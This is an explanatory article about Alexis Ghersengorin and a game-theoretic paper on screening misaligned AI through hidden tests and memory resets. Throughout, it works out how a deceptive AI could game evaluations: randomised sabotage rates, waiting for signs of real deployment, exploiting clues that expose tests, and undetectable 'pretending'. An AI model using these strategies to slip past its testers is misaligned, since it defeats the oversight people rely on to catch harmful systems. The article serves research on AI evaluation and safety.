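# Alexis Ghersengorin on imperfect recall as a way to screen misaligned AI

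## Ghersengorin and the problem of testing an AI that knows it is being tested

Alexis Ghersengorin is a microeconomic theorist who co-wrote a working paper on how to test an artificial intelligence (AI) system that may be concealing its aims. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) asked what the owner of such a system could learn from tests if the AI could neither remember earlier tests nor tell a test from real use. In their mathematical model, the owner can expose many misaligned AIs and partly restrain those that go undetected. Ghersengorin's only other known work on AI is a 2025 paper, also co-written, so credit for the arguments in both papers is shared.

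He defended his doctoral thesis at the Paris School of Economics, *Essays in Decision Theory and Information Design* (2022), in December 2022, though he dates the doctorate to 2023. From 2023 to 2025 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, at the Global Priorities Institute and Nuffield College, and he then moved to the University of Bonn. He has most likely since taken up a post at CY Cergy, a university near Paris. His homepage, *Alexis Ghersengorin*, is dated December 2025 but describes him as a postdoc at Bonn who "will join" Cergy in September 2025. His author record in EconPapers, a catalogue of economics research, is titled *Details about Alexis Ghersengorin* and lists Cergy's economics laboratory and a research group named GRAPE, but not Bonn.

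Ghersengorin's main field is information design, the study of who should know what in a strategic setting. One chapter of his thesis, on sellers who charge different buyers different prices, shows that a policy favouring the poorest buyers may have to leave the seller some extra profit. He returned to the subject in a joint paper, *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024). The AI paper applies the same approach to an AI and its tester. Chen and colleagues place it in a line of work that includes Laura Doval and Jeff Ely's study of how to shape what players know at each step of a game, but they drop the earlier work's requirement that players remember everything. On the August 2023 version of his homepage, Ghersengorin mentions a visit to Northwestern University under Ely's guidance.

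### Why an ordinary test fails

In the paper, the principal is the person or firm that decides whether to deploy an AI. The AI may be an aligned type, which wants what the principal wants, or a misaligned type, which prefers a different action. The principal cannot see which type she has because, the authors argue, machine learning does not yet supply tools for reading a system's preferences. She also cannot restrict its actions or punish it. She can test it and use the results to decide whether to deploy it on the real task.

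Suppose the AI has situational awareness, meaning that it understands its own circumstances well enough to recognise a test. Both types then do whatever gets them deployed. Once deployed, the aligned type takes the good action, which is the one the principal wants. The misaligned type passes the test because only the real task offers it anything it cares about, and then takes the bad action, a pattern researchers call deceptive alignment. Since the two types leave identical test records, a principal who thought beforehand that the AI had a 30% chance of being misaligned must still think so after any number of tests. A stricter pass mark does not help, because both types will meet it. The test also does nothing to improve the AI's conduct afterwards, and Chen and colleagues call such a test "worthless".

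The argument applies only to a strategic AI, one that always recognises tests and whose aims concern the world outside them. Ordinary testing will catch an AI that takes the bad action out of habit or mistakes a test for real deployment.

### Delegation without control, screening without money

Economists have worked on similar problems for decades. In the literature on delegation, which goes back to Bengt Holmström's 1984 paper, a principal leaves a decision to a better-informed agent. She cannot pay or fine him for what he does, so she controls him by limiting his options. Tariff caps, which Manuel Amador and Kyle Bagwell analysed in 2013, are one example, since they let a government choose any tariff below a ceiling. Most of these models assume that the principal knows what the agent wants and lacks only some fact that the agent can observe. Alexander Frankel's 2014 paper is closer to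 the AI case because its principal doesn't know the agent's preferences either. Frankel looked for the rule that does best against the worst preferences the agent might have.

Chen and colleagues keep that uncertainty about preferences but remove the menu. Their principal can only let the AI do as it likes or refuse to deploy it, because she can recognise a good result once the AI has acted but cannot tell in advance which action will produce it. She therefore cannot exclude the bad action from a menu.

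They also draw on the study of screening without money, citing Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser's 1982 paper on targeting benefits through restrictions on the recipients. Someone who hands out a benefit and cannot verify need may attach a burden to claiming it, such as a long queue. The burden sorts people if it weighs more heavily on those the giver wants to keep out. A recognisable test imposes no such burden, because the misaligned type gives up nothing by taking a good action that has no consequences. If the AI cannot rule out that the task is real, the misaligned type may be giving up its only chance to get what it wants when it takes the good action, while the aligned type gives up nothing. So the principal needs a way to keep the AI unsure, and Chen and colleagues chose to limit its memory.

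### The absentminded driver

In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if it cannot remember something it did or knew earlier in the game. Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, and game theorists then mostly studied games with perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) reopened the subject with a story about a man in a bar planning his drive home.

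A driver has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he must spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The intersections look alike, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another.

A plan can attach an action only to what the driver perceives at the moment he acts. "Continue at the first, exit at the second" relies on a fact he will not have, so one rule has to serve for both places. If the rule is always to exit he gets 0, and if it is always to continue he gets 1. Tossing a coin at each intersection does better. Let p be his probability of continuing. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

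4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The coin toss (p = 1/2) is worth 1.25. The best plan is to exit with probability 1/3 (p = 2/3), which is worth 4/3.

The driver must draw lots afresh at each intersection. If he drew once in the bar and stuck to the result, he would get a payoff of either 0 or 1. Fresh draws give him some chance of acting differently at two intersections he cannot tell apart. But the probabilities must be the same at both, because he applies the same rule each time and cannot remember the first draw to correct for it. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), players with imperfect recall need to randomise in general. The paper adds that questions of equilibrium, which normally concern several players, arise even for one forgetful agent, because it has trouble coordinating its actions with those it takes at other times. An AI that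 cannot tell tests from deployment is in the same position, because it will behave well in the real task with the same probability it uses to pass the tests.

### When the plan and the moment disagree

The trouble begins when the driver reaches an intersection and thinks again. Under his plan he always comes to the first intersection and comes to the second on two nights out of three. Over many nights, then, three fifths of his arrivals are at the first, and 0.6 seems a sensible probability to give it. Suppose he may now choose a new p for this intersection and any later one. His expected payoff is

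0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to the plan. He now wants to exit with probability 2/3, twice the probability he chose in the bar. Yet he has learned nothing, since he knew all along that he would reach an intersection, and his preferences have not changed.

The only strategy he would not want to revise in this way is to exit with probability 5/9. Judged from the bar, that strategy is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than he could expect from tossing a coin.

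Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was any paradox. On their view, a driver at one intersection decides only what to do there and must take his choice at the other as given. Suppose he expects to exit at the other with probability 1/3. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing now is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had already made the same calculation, which they called the "modified multiself" approach, and had proved that the best advance plan always satisfies it, though some inferior plans do too.

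Most of the other replies also arrived at 1/3, by different arguments, though Barton Lipman described a way of reasoning that leads to 5/9. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* likewise finds the danger that the driver will renege "only apparent". Piccione and Rubinstein, who began the argument, were less sure. They reviewed the replies in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) and wrote of the paradox that they were "still confused about its resolution". They objected that nobody had shown why a driver reconsidering what to do at the present intersection may not also reconsider what he will do at later ones.

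Chen and colleagues leave the dispute open and assume that the AI acts consistently over time, so that at each moment it endorses the plan it would have made before the start. An agent can do this only if the way it forms beliefs fits the way it evaluates choices.

To form its beliefs, the agent may count moments, as the driver did to reach 0.6, which philosophers call the self-indication assumption. Or it may use the self-sampling assumption, dividing the probability of each way the night could go evenly among the moments in it, which gives the first intersection a probability of 2/3. To choose an action, the agent may use causal decision theory and treat only its present action as under its control, or use evidential decision theory and treat its present choice as settling what it does at every moment it cannot tell apart from this one.

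Causal evaluation fits with counting moments, as in the calculation where both options came to 1.6. Evidential evaluation fits with dividing, which gives each p the same value at the intersection as in the bar, 4p − 3p². A mismatch can lose money. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a fair coin that decides whether a player faces one decision or two in succession, all of which look the same. A player who divides probabilities gives the single-decision case one half, and so accepts a bet that pays $1.10 in that case and costs $1 otherwise. In the two-decision case the player accepts twice and loses $2, so the average loss is 45 cents. The player would have refused the bet if it had treated both acceptances as one choice.

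The assumption of consistency is easier to defend as a claim about how a capable AI should reason than as a description of how AIs do reason. Chen and colleagues reason that an AI shrewd enough to deceive its testers will also be shrewd enough to avoid working against its own plans. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that an AI agent should judge its actions by their effect on the payoff it expected before the game began. Neither argument rests on observation of trained systems. An AI that revised its plans on the spot, as the troubled driver does, could choose its actions with different probabilities from those in the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that a principal who can choose the AI's architecture might want to induce such inconsistency.

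### Why forgetting suits software

In 1997, Piccione and Rubinstein conceded that imperfect recall would become important for economics only when a model using it clearly explained some economic phenomenon. Human agents rarely forget when their employer wants them to, but a principal can make an AI start every run with identical memories, either by running many copies in parallel or by running one repeatedly and returning it to the same initial state each time.

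The word "forgetting" is slightly misleading for the parallel version, because no copy ever had the experiences of the others. In 1957, John Isbell proposed a reading of imperfect recall that fits this case almost literally. He pictured the decision maker as an organisation of many agents with the same interests, who act at different moments on common instructions.

Poor memory only hurts the driver, who would get home every night if he could remember whether he had passed the first exit. In games with more than one player, however, better memory can hurt. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that giving one player perfect recall can reduce every player's payoff, including that player's own, to an arbitrarily small fraction of what it was. An AI's memory can cause this kind of harm if it leaves a wary principal with no safe way to deploy the system, because then even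 the aligned type achieves nothing.

Copying and resetting an AI is not enough for the principal, because a reset AI may still work out where it is from a date or a leftover file. Piccione and Rubinstein do not let their driver use any outside device to keep track of the exits, and Chen and colleagues similarly assume that the principal can make tests and deployment look the same.

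## The 2024 model: how tests and forgetting expose or restrain a misaligned AI

The model of Chen and colleagues is a game with five steps. In the first step, a principal who can reset an AI's memory and disguise her tests decides how many tests to run and what to do with the results.

1. The principal announces the number of tests, N, and a deployment policy, which is a rule stating how likely she is to deploy the AI after each possible set of results.
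2. Chance picks the AI's type. It is misaligned with probability π, and only the AI learns which type it is.
3. The AI takes either the good or the bad action in each of the N tests.
4. The principal looks at the results and follows her policy.
5. If she deploys the AI, it chooses between the same two actions once more, this time on the real task.

Actions have payoffs only at the fifth step. The principal gains G from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one, and the aligned type has the same payoffs. The misaligned type gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If the principal does not deploy the AI, everyone gets 0. G and R are each the ratio of one party's gain to that same party's loss, so nobody has to compare the principal's gains with the AI's. If G = 2, for example, the principal's gain from the good action is twice her loss from the bad one.

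A misaligned type with these payoffs would rather not be deployed than do the principal's work. Chen and colleagues chose this as the worst case. They also offer a second reading of the two actions, in which the right action depends on a fact that only the AI can see. The aligned type picks the action that suits the fact, and the misaligned type picks the other.

The results below all assume that the principal can commit to the number of tests and the policy she announced, and that the AI knows both. The AI cannot tell the tests apart from one another or from deployment. Like the absentminded driver, it therefore takes the good action with the same probability p each time, independently of its other draws.

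### The misaligned AI's gamble

Suppose the principal deploys the AI only if every test result was good. The aligned type then always takes the good action (p = 1), because that action gets it deployed and is also what it prefers to do after deployment.

If the misaligned type always takes the good action, it passes every test and then loses 1 in deployment. If it always takes the bad action, it never gets that far and receives 0. With some p in between, it passes all the tests with probability p^N and then takes the bad action in deployment with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff is

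p^N[(1 − p)R − p] = p^N[R − (R + 1)p].

This is positive for any p between 0 and R/(R + 1), so the misaligned type does best to gamble, which sometimes exposes it during a test.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, explain this need to randomise algebraically. When a player may face the same situation several times without knowing it, the probability it gives an action is multiplied by itself, and the payoff becomes a polynomial of higher degree. That payoff can be highest at a probability strictly between 0 and 1. In the 2024 model, the same p applies to N + 1 separate draws.

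The peak is where the slope of the payoff is zero. Differentiating with respect to p gives

p^(N − 1)[NR − (N + 1)(R + 1)p].

The bracket is positive when p is small and changes sign only once, at

p* = (N/(N + 1)) · (R/(R + 1)).

The payoff therefore rises until p* and falls after it. Chen and colleagues describe the payoff as concave, which is true only for N = 1, but their proof just needs a single peak.

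Deployment would be worth nothing to the misaligned type at p = R/(R + 1). It chooses a lower value, p* = R/(R + 1) × N/(N + 1). Substituting p* into R − (R + 1)p gives R/(N + 1), which is the payoff a misaligned AI that passes can expect from deployment.

More tests raise p* because they make good behaviour more useful to the misaligned type. If it increases p by 1%, its chance of passing all N tests rises by about N%, while its resulting loss in deployment is the same for any N.

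Even so, the chance of passing them all falls. It can be written as

(p*)^N = (N/(N + 1))^N · (R/(R + 1))^N.

The part that depends only on N falls from 1/2 with a single test towards 1/e, about 0.37, as tests are added. The part that contains R shrinks by the same proportion with each added test and approaches zero. The misaligned type can improve its behaviour only up to R/(R + 1), but the principal can keep adding tests.

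### A worked case

Let R = 1, G = 1 and π = 1/2. Under the all-good policy the principal's expected payoff is

(1 − π)G + πp^N[Gp − (1 − p)],

where the first term comes from aligned AIs and the second from misaligned ones that get through.

| Tests | Misaligned AI's probability of the good action | Chance that it passes every test | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0.4375 |
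| 2 | 33% | 11% | 0.481 |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% | 0.499 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 0.49998 |

Without tests, a misaligned AI always takes the bad action, and the expected loss cancels the principal's expected gain from an aligned one, so her expected payoff is zero. If she could see the AI's type, she would deploy only the aligned type and her expected payoff would be 0.5. One test raises her expected payoff to seven eighths of that amount, and five tests leave it about a thousandth short.

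Most of the improvement comes from the screening effect, in which misaligned AIs take the bad action in a test and so reveal themselves. One test catches three quarters of them. If the AI passes that test, the principal's probability that it is misaligned drops from 50% to 20%. If it passes five tests, the probability drops to 1.2%.

Testing also has a disciplining effect on misaligned AIs that pass. After five tests, such an AI takes the good action in deployment 42% of the time, whereas an untested one never does. The AI randomizes independently each time it acts, so even after passing all five tests, a misaligned AI is still more likely than not to take the bad action next.

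The principal gains nothing by deploying only some of the AIs with perfect records. If she tossed a coin before deploying each one, she would halve the misaligned type's payoff at every value of p, so that type would still choose p*. She would also halve her own payoff.

It takes more tests to screen out a misaligned AI that has more to gain. Suppose R = 9 and G = 0.1, so that the principal loses ten times as much from a failure as she gains from a success. A misaligned AI now passes five tests 24% of the time, ten tests 13% of the time and fifty tests 0.2% of the time. If half of all AIs are misaligned, a principal who can run only one or two tests should not deploy the AI at all, because her expected loss from misaligned AIs that pass exceeds her expected gain from aligned ones.

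### Why the misaligned type's loss matters

The chance of passing falls to zero only because the misaligned type gets a negative payoff from taking the good action in deployment. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025), the other AI paper Ghersengorin co-wrote, sets that payoff at 0 instead of −1 in an example about a coding assistant. A company runs the assistant on 1,000 tests, rejects it if it ever produces insecure code, and otherwise uses it 10,000 times.

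A misaligned assistant that sabotaged 1% of its tasks out of fixed habit would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing the tests. If it did pass, it would plant 100 vulnerabilities on average. A strategic assistant that cannot tell tests from real work chooses to sabotage only about 0.1% of its tasks. It passes 37% of the time and then plants about ten vulnerabilities on average.

Running ten times as many tests would leave the chance of passing at about 37%, but it would cut the expected number of vulnerabilities to one. The strategic coding assistant lowers its rate of sabotage as the number of tests grows, just fast enough to keep its chance of passing steady. With a payoff of 0 from the good action, the misaligned type loses nothing by behaving well almost all the time, so it has no reason to keep p below R/(R + 1). Tewolde and colleagues write that an agent with some positive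 probability of acting badly becomes exponentially unlikely to escape notice as the number of tests grows, which is right if that probability stays fixed.

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues let the misaligned type's payoff from the good action be any number L. The formula becomes p* = (N/(N + 1)) · R/(R − L), capped at 1. If L is positive, the misaligned type would rather be useful than idle, and a few tests can control it completely. With R = 3 and L = 1, for instance, two tests make it take the good action every time, in both tests and deployment, and the principal gets G from either type.

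### When a misaligned AI is worth deploying

Even with the loss back at −1, the principal may not want to exclude every misaligned AI. One that takes the good action with probability p is worth pG − (1 − p) to her, so she breaks even at p = 1/(G + 1). The misaligned type breaks even at p = R/(R + 1). No deployment policy can make it take the good action with a higher probability than that, because it can always get at least 0 by choosing the bad action every time.

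The principal can therefore profit from a misaligned AI only if her break-even point lies below the AI's:

1/(G + 1) < R/(R + 1), which simplifies to R > 1/G.

When R is at or below 1/G, even the most restrained misaligned AI she could get would at best break even for her. The best she can do is then to deploy only aligned AIs, which is worth (1 − π)G. The worked case with R = 1 and G = 1 is exactly on the boundary R = 1/G, and both parties break even at 50%.

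Now let R = 3, and keep G = 1 and π = 1/2. The principal still breaks even at 50%, but the misaligned type is willing to take the good action up to 75% of the time. At that rate a misaligned AI is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 to her, so she would like to deploy it. The all-good policy mostly prevents her from doing so. Her payoff under it peaks at 0.513 with four tests and then falls back towards 0.5, as further tests reject AIs she could have used.

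Chen and colleagues therefore use a cutoff instead of requiring a perfect record. The principal deploys the AI if the share of good actions in its tests is at least c, where c is slightly below R/(R + 1). By the law of large numbers, the share of good actions over many tests will be close to p. A misaligned AI is almost never deployed if its p is clearly below c, and if its p is clearly above c, it is almost always deployed but behaves better than it needed to. Its best choice is a p barely above c, which gets it deployed nearly every time if there are enough tests.

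The principal can move c closer to 75% as the number of tests grows. In the limit she deploys every AI, gaining 1 from an aligned one and 0.5 from a misaligned one, so her expected payoff approaches 0.75. She would get only 0.5 from knowing the type in advance, because a misaligned AI she had already identified would have no reason to restrain itself. This result requires commitment because she must be willing to turn away an AI that misses the cutoff even though it would still be worth deploying.

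### Proposition 1

The paper's Proposition 1 covers both sides of the dividing line. Suppose the principal can commit to any number of tests up to a maximum N̄ and to any deployment policy, and the AI has imperfect recall. Then she can choose the tests and the policy so that, as N̄ grows without limit, her payoff approaches

- (1 − π)G, if R ≤ 1/G;
- (1 − π)G + π[(R/(R + 1))G − 1/(R + 1)], if R > 1/G.

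Chen and colleagues call these her first-best payoffs. No other arrangement of the tests or the AI's memory could give her more, because the misaligned type will not accept an expected loss.

The proof for R ≤ 1/G uses the all-good policy with every available test, which drives the misaligned type's chance of passing to zero. For R > 1/G, the proof first considers any fixed cutoff c below R/(R + 1). With enough tests, a misaligned AI can choose a p slightly above c and collect almost R − (R + 1)c, which is positive. With a much lower p, it would almost never be deployed, and a much higher p would reduce its payoff. As the number of tests grows, its p must therefore approach c and its chance of deployment must approach 1. The principal can then raise c slowly towards R/(R + 1) to reach the limit.

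In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Fudenberg and Liang (2025) summarise the result by saying that a principal with sufficiently many tests attains the first best through screening and disciplining. Strictly, Proposition 1 describes a limit, which a finite number of tests only approaches. When R is below 1/G, screening leaves so few misaligned AIs that their restraint in deployment hardly matters. When R is above 1/G, almost all of them pass, and the principal's extra gain comes entirely from their restraint.

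The principal may need far more tests to get that extra gain. With R = 3, G = 1, π = 1/2 and a cutoff of 70%, the misaligned type facing a hundred tests takes the good action about 69% of the time and passes about half the time. The principal's payoff is then roughly 0.60. With a thousand tests, the misaligned type takes the good action about 71% of the time and passes nearly 80% of the time, and her payoff rises to about 0.67. Even with unlimited tests, a 70% cutoff would give her only 0.70.

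Chen and colleagues acknowledge that schemes with the same limit may screen or discipline at different speeds, and suggest studying other schemes for a finite number of tests. In their model tests are free, so the principal has no reason to stop early. Kovařík and colleagues say that more realistic models should include the cost of testing, among other features.

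## What the result depends on: binding promises, forgetting and hidden tests

Proposition 1 assumes that the principal keeps her word, and that the AI forgets and finds no evidence of whether a task is real. It also assumes that a misaligned AI would rather sit idle than do the principal's work. Chen and colleagues relax these assumptions one at a time.

### When a promise does not bind

When R = 3, G = 1 and π = 1/2, with a thousand tests and a cutoff of 70%, a misaligned AI takes the good action about 71% of the time, so deploying it is worth 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42 to the principal. If it has an unlucky run and scores 69%, she gets 0 by keeping her promise to reject it and expects 0.42 by breaking that promise. If nothing binds her to the promise, she deploys the AI. An AI that foresees this gains nothing by behaving well in tests, so it takes the bad action every time.

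If the AI always takes the bad action, though, the principal goes back to rejecting any AI that misbehaves, which gives the AI a reason to behave again. The only equilibrium is where a misaligned AI is worth exactly 0 to the principal, at p = 1/(G + 1).

An equilibrium is a situation where neither side gains by changing its behaviour. The usual version, Nash equilibrium, may not exist when a player forgets. Chen and colleagues therefore use a version in which each action must be the best available given what the same player does at other moments, much as Aumann and colleagues' driver takes his choice at the other exit as given. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that every game with imperfect recall has an equilibrium based on this causal reasoning.

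Proposition 2 describes what the principal can achieve without commitment. When R is at or below 1/G, she loses nothing by lacking it. A misaligned AI never behaves well enough to be worth deploying, so she wants to reject it after a single bad action whether or not she promised to. She must also want to deploy an AI with a perfect record, which takes enough tests to overcome her suspicion. With R = 9 and G = 0.1, three tests are enough if half of all AIs are misaligned, and twelve are enough if nine in ten are.

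When R is above 1/G, the equilibrium number of tests is (R + 1)/(RG − 1), rounded up. With R = 3 and G = 1, that is two. The principal deploys the AI only if it passes both tests, and a misaligned AI takes the good action half the time. A quarter of misaligned AIs are therefore deployed, and on average they neither help nor hurt her. Her payoff is 0.5, whereas with a binding promise she could approach 0.75.

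Because the number of tests is rounded to a whole number, the principal sometimes has to deploy the AI despite a bad action. With R = 4 and G = 1 the formula gives 5/3, so there are again two tests, but under the all-good policy a misaligned AI would take the good action 53% of the time. The principal would then want to deploy even after a failure. In equilibrium, if the AI passes the first test and fails the second, she still deploys it one time in five, which is just enough to lower the misaligned AI's rate of good actions to 50%.

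By Corollary 1, no equilibrium gives her more than (1 − π)G. If p were above 1/(G + 1), she would deploy the AI whatever its results, and p would drop to 0. So p cannot be above 1/(G + 1) in equilibrium, and a misaligned AI can never add to her payoff. To get more, she needs some way to make a binding promise. Traders in confidential ideas have a similar difficulty. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), they cannot credibly promise to use what they learn only for mutual benefit, and patents and non-disclosure agreements are costly and imperfectly enforced.

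### An AI with a full memory

The principal can keep an AI from knowing whether it is being tested without making it forget, by drawing the number of tests at random and not revealing it. The AI remembers every earlier task, so it may know that it is on its fourth, but it does not know whether the fourth is a test or deployment. For this to work, the principal still has to make tests and deployment look alike.

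By Proposition 4, a principal who can commit reaches the same limits with an AI that remembers as with a forgetful one. To screen, she might commit to picking a number of tests from 0 to 99, each equally likely, and deploying the AI only if all its results are good. A misaligned AI then takes the bad action on its first task, because a later task is no more likely to be the real one and by waiting it risks doing good work in deployment. The principal catches it 99 times out of 100, missing it only when she draws no tests and deploys it at once.

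To discipline the AI, the principal makes later tasks more likely to be the real one. If each is (R + 1)/R times as likely as the one before, a misaligned AI is just willing to wait. If the probabilities rise slightly faster, it behaves well until the last possible task, the only one it knows to be real. With R = 3 and at most nine tests, deployment falls on that last task about 26% of the time. In the other 74% of cases, the misaligned AI does good work on the real task. With G = 1 and π = 1/2, the principal's payoff is about 0.735, close to the limit of 0.75. With a forgetful AI and the 70% cutoff, she needed a thousand tests to reach 0.67. A principal who can bind herself may therefore do better if she doesn't make the AI forget.

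But this promise is much harder to keep. Suppose the draw selects the last possible task for deployment. She then has to deploy the AI, even though she has learned nothing about its type from its perfect record and knows that a misaligned AI will certainly take the bad action. With a forgetful AI, the only awkward thing she has to do is turn away a system that would have been worth using, which Chen and colleagues regard as a far weaker demand.

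According to Proposition 5, without commitment a random number of tests is useless against an AI with a full memory. The principal can do no better than ignore the tests and decide on her prior, which is worth the larger of 0 and (1 − π)G − π. The argument works backwards from the last possible task, where a misaligned AI knows that it is in deployment and takes the bad action. The principal will deploy an AI there only if she is confident enough that it is aligned. Chen and colleagues argue that good results cannot have made her more confident, because a misaligned AI would have produced the same ones. So if she was too suspicious to deploy the AI at the start, she won't deploy it on the last task either. The task before then becomes the last possible one, and the reasoning repeats until no task is left.

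This argument has a gap. A misaligned AI that thinks the present task may be real will sometimes take the bad action in a test, as it does in the screening scheme above, so good results do lower the principal's suspicion.

For example, suppose R = 3, G = 1 and π = 1/2, and the principal can run at most one test. She deploys the AI without testing with probability 3/7. Otherwise she runs one test and deploys the AI if it passes. A misaligned AI takes the good action on its first task with probability 1/3, and takes the bad action on the second task if it reaches it.

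- For the misaligned AI, starting with the bad action is worth 3/7 × 3 = 9/7. Starting with the good action is worth −3/7 + 4/7 × 3, which is also 9/7.
- For the principal, deploying at once is worth 1/2 + 1/2 × (1/3 − 2/3) = 1/3. Testing first is worth 1/2 − 1/2 × 1/3, which is also 1/3.

Neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. It gives the principal a payoff of 1/3, whereas the upper bound in Proposition 5 is 0. If she can run up to two tests, a similar equilibrium gives her about 0.43, and with more tests her payoff approaches 0.5.

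The proposition therefore looks too strong, as does the paper's claim that tests help an uncommitted principal only if the AI is forgetful. Chen and colleagues do not give a longer proof in their appendix, which opens with a warning that the proofs "are not yet written in a reader-friendly way".

### Clues

With or without forgetting, the principal needs tests that look real. Perfect disguise is hard to achieve, so Proposition 3 considers a forgetful AI that sees a clue before each action, while the principal can make binding promises. The clue may be a good guide to where the AI is and may even reveal what it did earlier. The principal can still screen out nearly every misaligned AI by running enough tests, provided that every clue the AI could see has at least some minimum probability, ε, of appearing in any test, whatever has happened before.

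The proof is short. The AI can now choose a different probability of the good action for each clue. It will not go above R/(R + 1) after all of them, because it would then expect to lose by being in deployment. So there is at least one clue after which it takes the bad action with probability 1/(R + 1) or more. That clue has a probability of at least ε in every test, and the AI's chance of passing N tests is therefore at most

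(1 − ε/(R + 1))^N,

which falls to zero as N grows.

The bound also shows how slow screening can be. With R = 1 and ε = 1%, fewer than 1% of misaligned AIs pass a thousand tests. With ε = 0.1%, the bound after a thousand tests is still 61%, and the principal needs about ten thousand to bring it under 1%. Proposition 3 guarantees only what she would get by excluding every misaligned AI, so she may not get the extra gain from disciplining them.

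Lemma 8 works out a simple case. Each task carries a mark reading "test" or "deployment", and the mark is sometimes wrong. Let τ be the share of tests with the correct mark and δ the corresponding share of deployments, both between 1/2 and 1. If R is above (1 − δ)/δ, which is true of any R of 1 or more, and there are enough tests, a misaligned AI always takes the good action after a "test" mark. After a "deployment" mark it takes the good action with probability

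N/(N + 1) × [1 − 1/(δ(R + 1)) − τ/((1 − τ)N)].

Only tests with the wrong mark can catch it. This formula starts to apply once the number of tests reaches a threshold proportional to τ/(1 − τ), which grows without limit as the marks become more reliable.

Suppose R = 1 and the principal wants to let through only about one misaligned AI in 700. Without clues, she needs eight tests. If the marks are right 90% of the time in both places, she needs about a hundred. If the marks on tests are right 99% of the time, she needs about a thousand.

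An AI facing many different clues also has a harder problem to solve. Tewolde and colleagues point out that finding the best strategy under imperfect recall is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every such problem efficiently. In their experiments, a leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny cases, although simpler methods soon found strategies that no single change of action would improve. A real AI might settle for one of those strategies. Proposition 3 would still hold, because its proof assumes only that the AI avoids an expected loss in deployment.

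### When deployment gives itself away

The condition in Proposition 3 fails if the AI can see something in deployment that never appears in a test. Lemma 10 covers this case, where a deployed AI finds proof that the task is real with probability q and otherwise finds nothing. The AI may also sometimes be able to tell that it is being tested.

A misaligned AI can now wait for proof, taking the good action whenever it is unsure and the bad action only when it is certain. It then passes every test, and its expected payoff in deployment is qR − (1 − q), which is positive if q is above 1/(R + 1). Lemma 10 shows that running many tests gives perfect screening only if q is below that value. The threshold is 50% for R = 1, 10% for R = 9 and 1% for R = 99, so an AI with a lot to gain can benefit from waiting even for a very rare opportunity.

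Above the threshold, extra tests can make screening less effective. Let R = 9 and q = 20%, and suppose that no test ever reveals that it is a test. One test catches 44% of misaligned AIs, four tests catch 34%, and eight or more catch none. Each added test gives the AI more reason to behave well when it has seen no proof, until it always does. From then on it passes every test but takes the bad action in a fifth of its deployments.

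Kovařík and colleagues, who build on this lemma, call testing entirely uninformative in such a case. They also describe the reverse case, in which tests often contain clues that they are tests, while deployment seldom contains clues that it is real. Finding no clue is then the best evidence of deployment the AI can expect, so it takes the bad action when it finds none, and a test without clues will catch it.

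Passing these tests is therefore evidence of how an AI behaves when its task might be a test. But no number of passes can rule out that the AI is waiting for something it could see only in deployment.

### The payoff from good work

The screening result also depends on L, the misaligned AI's payoff from good work in deployment, which the main model sets at −1. For other values of L, and while p is below 1, the chance of passing every test is

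(N/(N + 1))^N × (R/(R − L))^N.

As N grows, the first factor approaches about 37%, as before. The second shrinks to zero if L is negative and stays at 1 if L = 0. If L is positive, p reaches 1 once N is at least R/L − 1, and the AI then passes every test.

With R = 3, the chances that a misaligned AI passes are as follows.

| L | 10 tests | 100 tests | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.2% | almost 0 | 0 |
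| −0.1 | 28% | 1.4% | 0 |
| 0 | 39% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 100% | 100% |

A small change in L turns a test that excludes nearly all misaligned AIs into one that they all pass. The principal faces less risk than this suggests, because the AIs that pass more easily also behave better afterwards. In every row, the chance that a misaligned AI passes and then takes the bad action falls to zero.

When L is positive, she does not need the AI to forget either. If she gives each task the same chance of being the real one, and that chance is below L/R, an AI with a full memory always takes the good action. Chen and colleagues prove these results in Appendix B.1, where they once mistakenly describe L as the payoff from the bad action. In their formulas, L goes with the good action and R with the bad one.

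### Tasks, successors and welfare

Chen and colleagues list three conditions for a task: the principal must be able to simulate it convincingly, the principal must be able to grade the AI's performance in tests, and the task must have consequences only in deployment. Their example of a task that is easy to grade, proving an important mathematical conjecture, fails the last condition because a proof is just as useful if the AI writes it during a test. They expect a trade-off between a task's economic value and how easily people can simulate or grade it, and they doubt that work involving long-term planning would qualify.

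Simulation may be the easier problem to solve. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test at most 2.6 times as often in simulated deployments as in real use. The gap between traditional evaluations and real use was much larger.

Poor grading does more damage. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, "pretend", which serves the misaligned AI's aims as well as possible without any risk of detection. The AI prefers pretending to honest work, and the grader cannot tell them apart. In the formulas above, the payoff from pretending replaces L. If that payoff is positive, enough tests will make the AI pretend every time. It then has a perfect record and does hidden harm in every deployment. Kovařík and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from a simple model that enough tests can make the harm as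 small as one likes.

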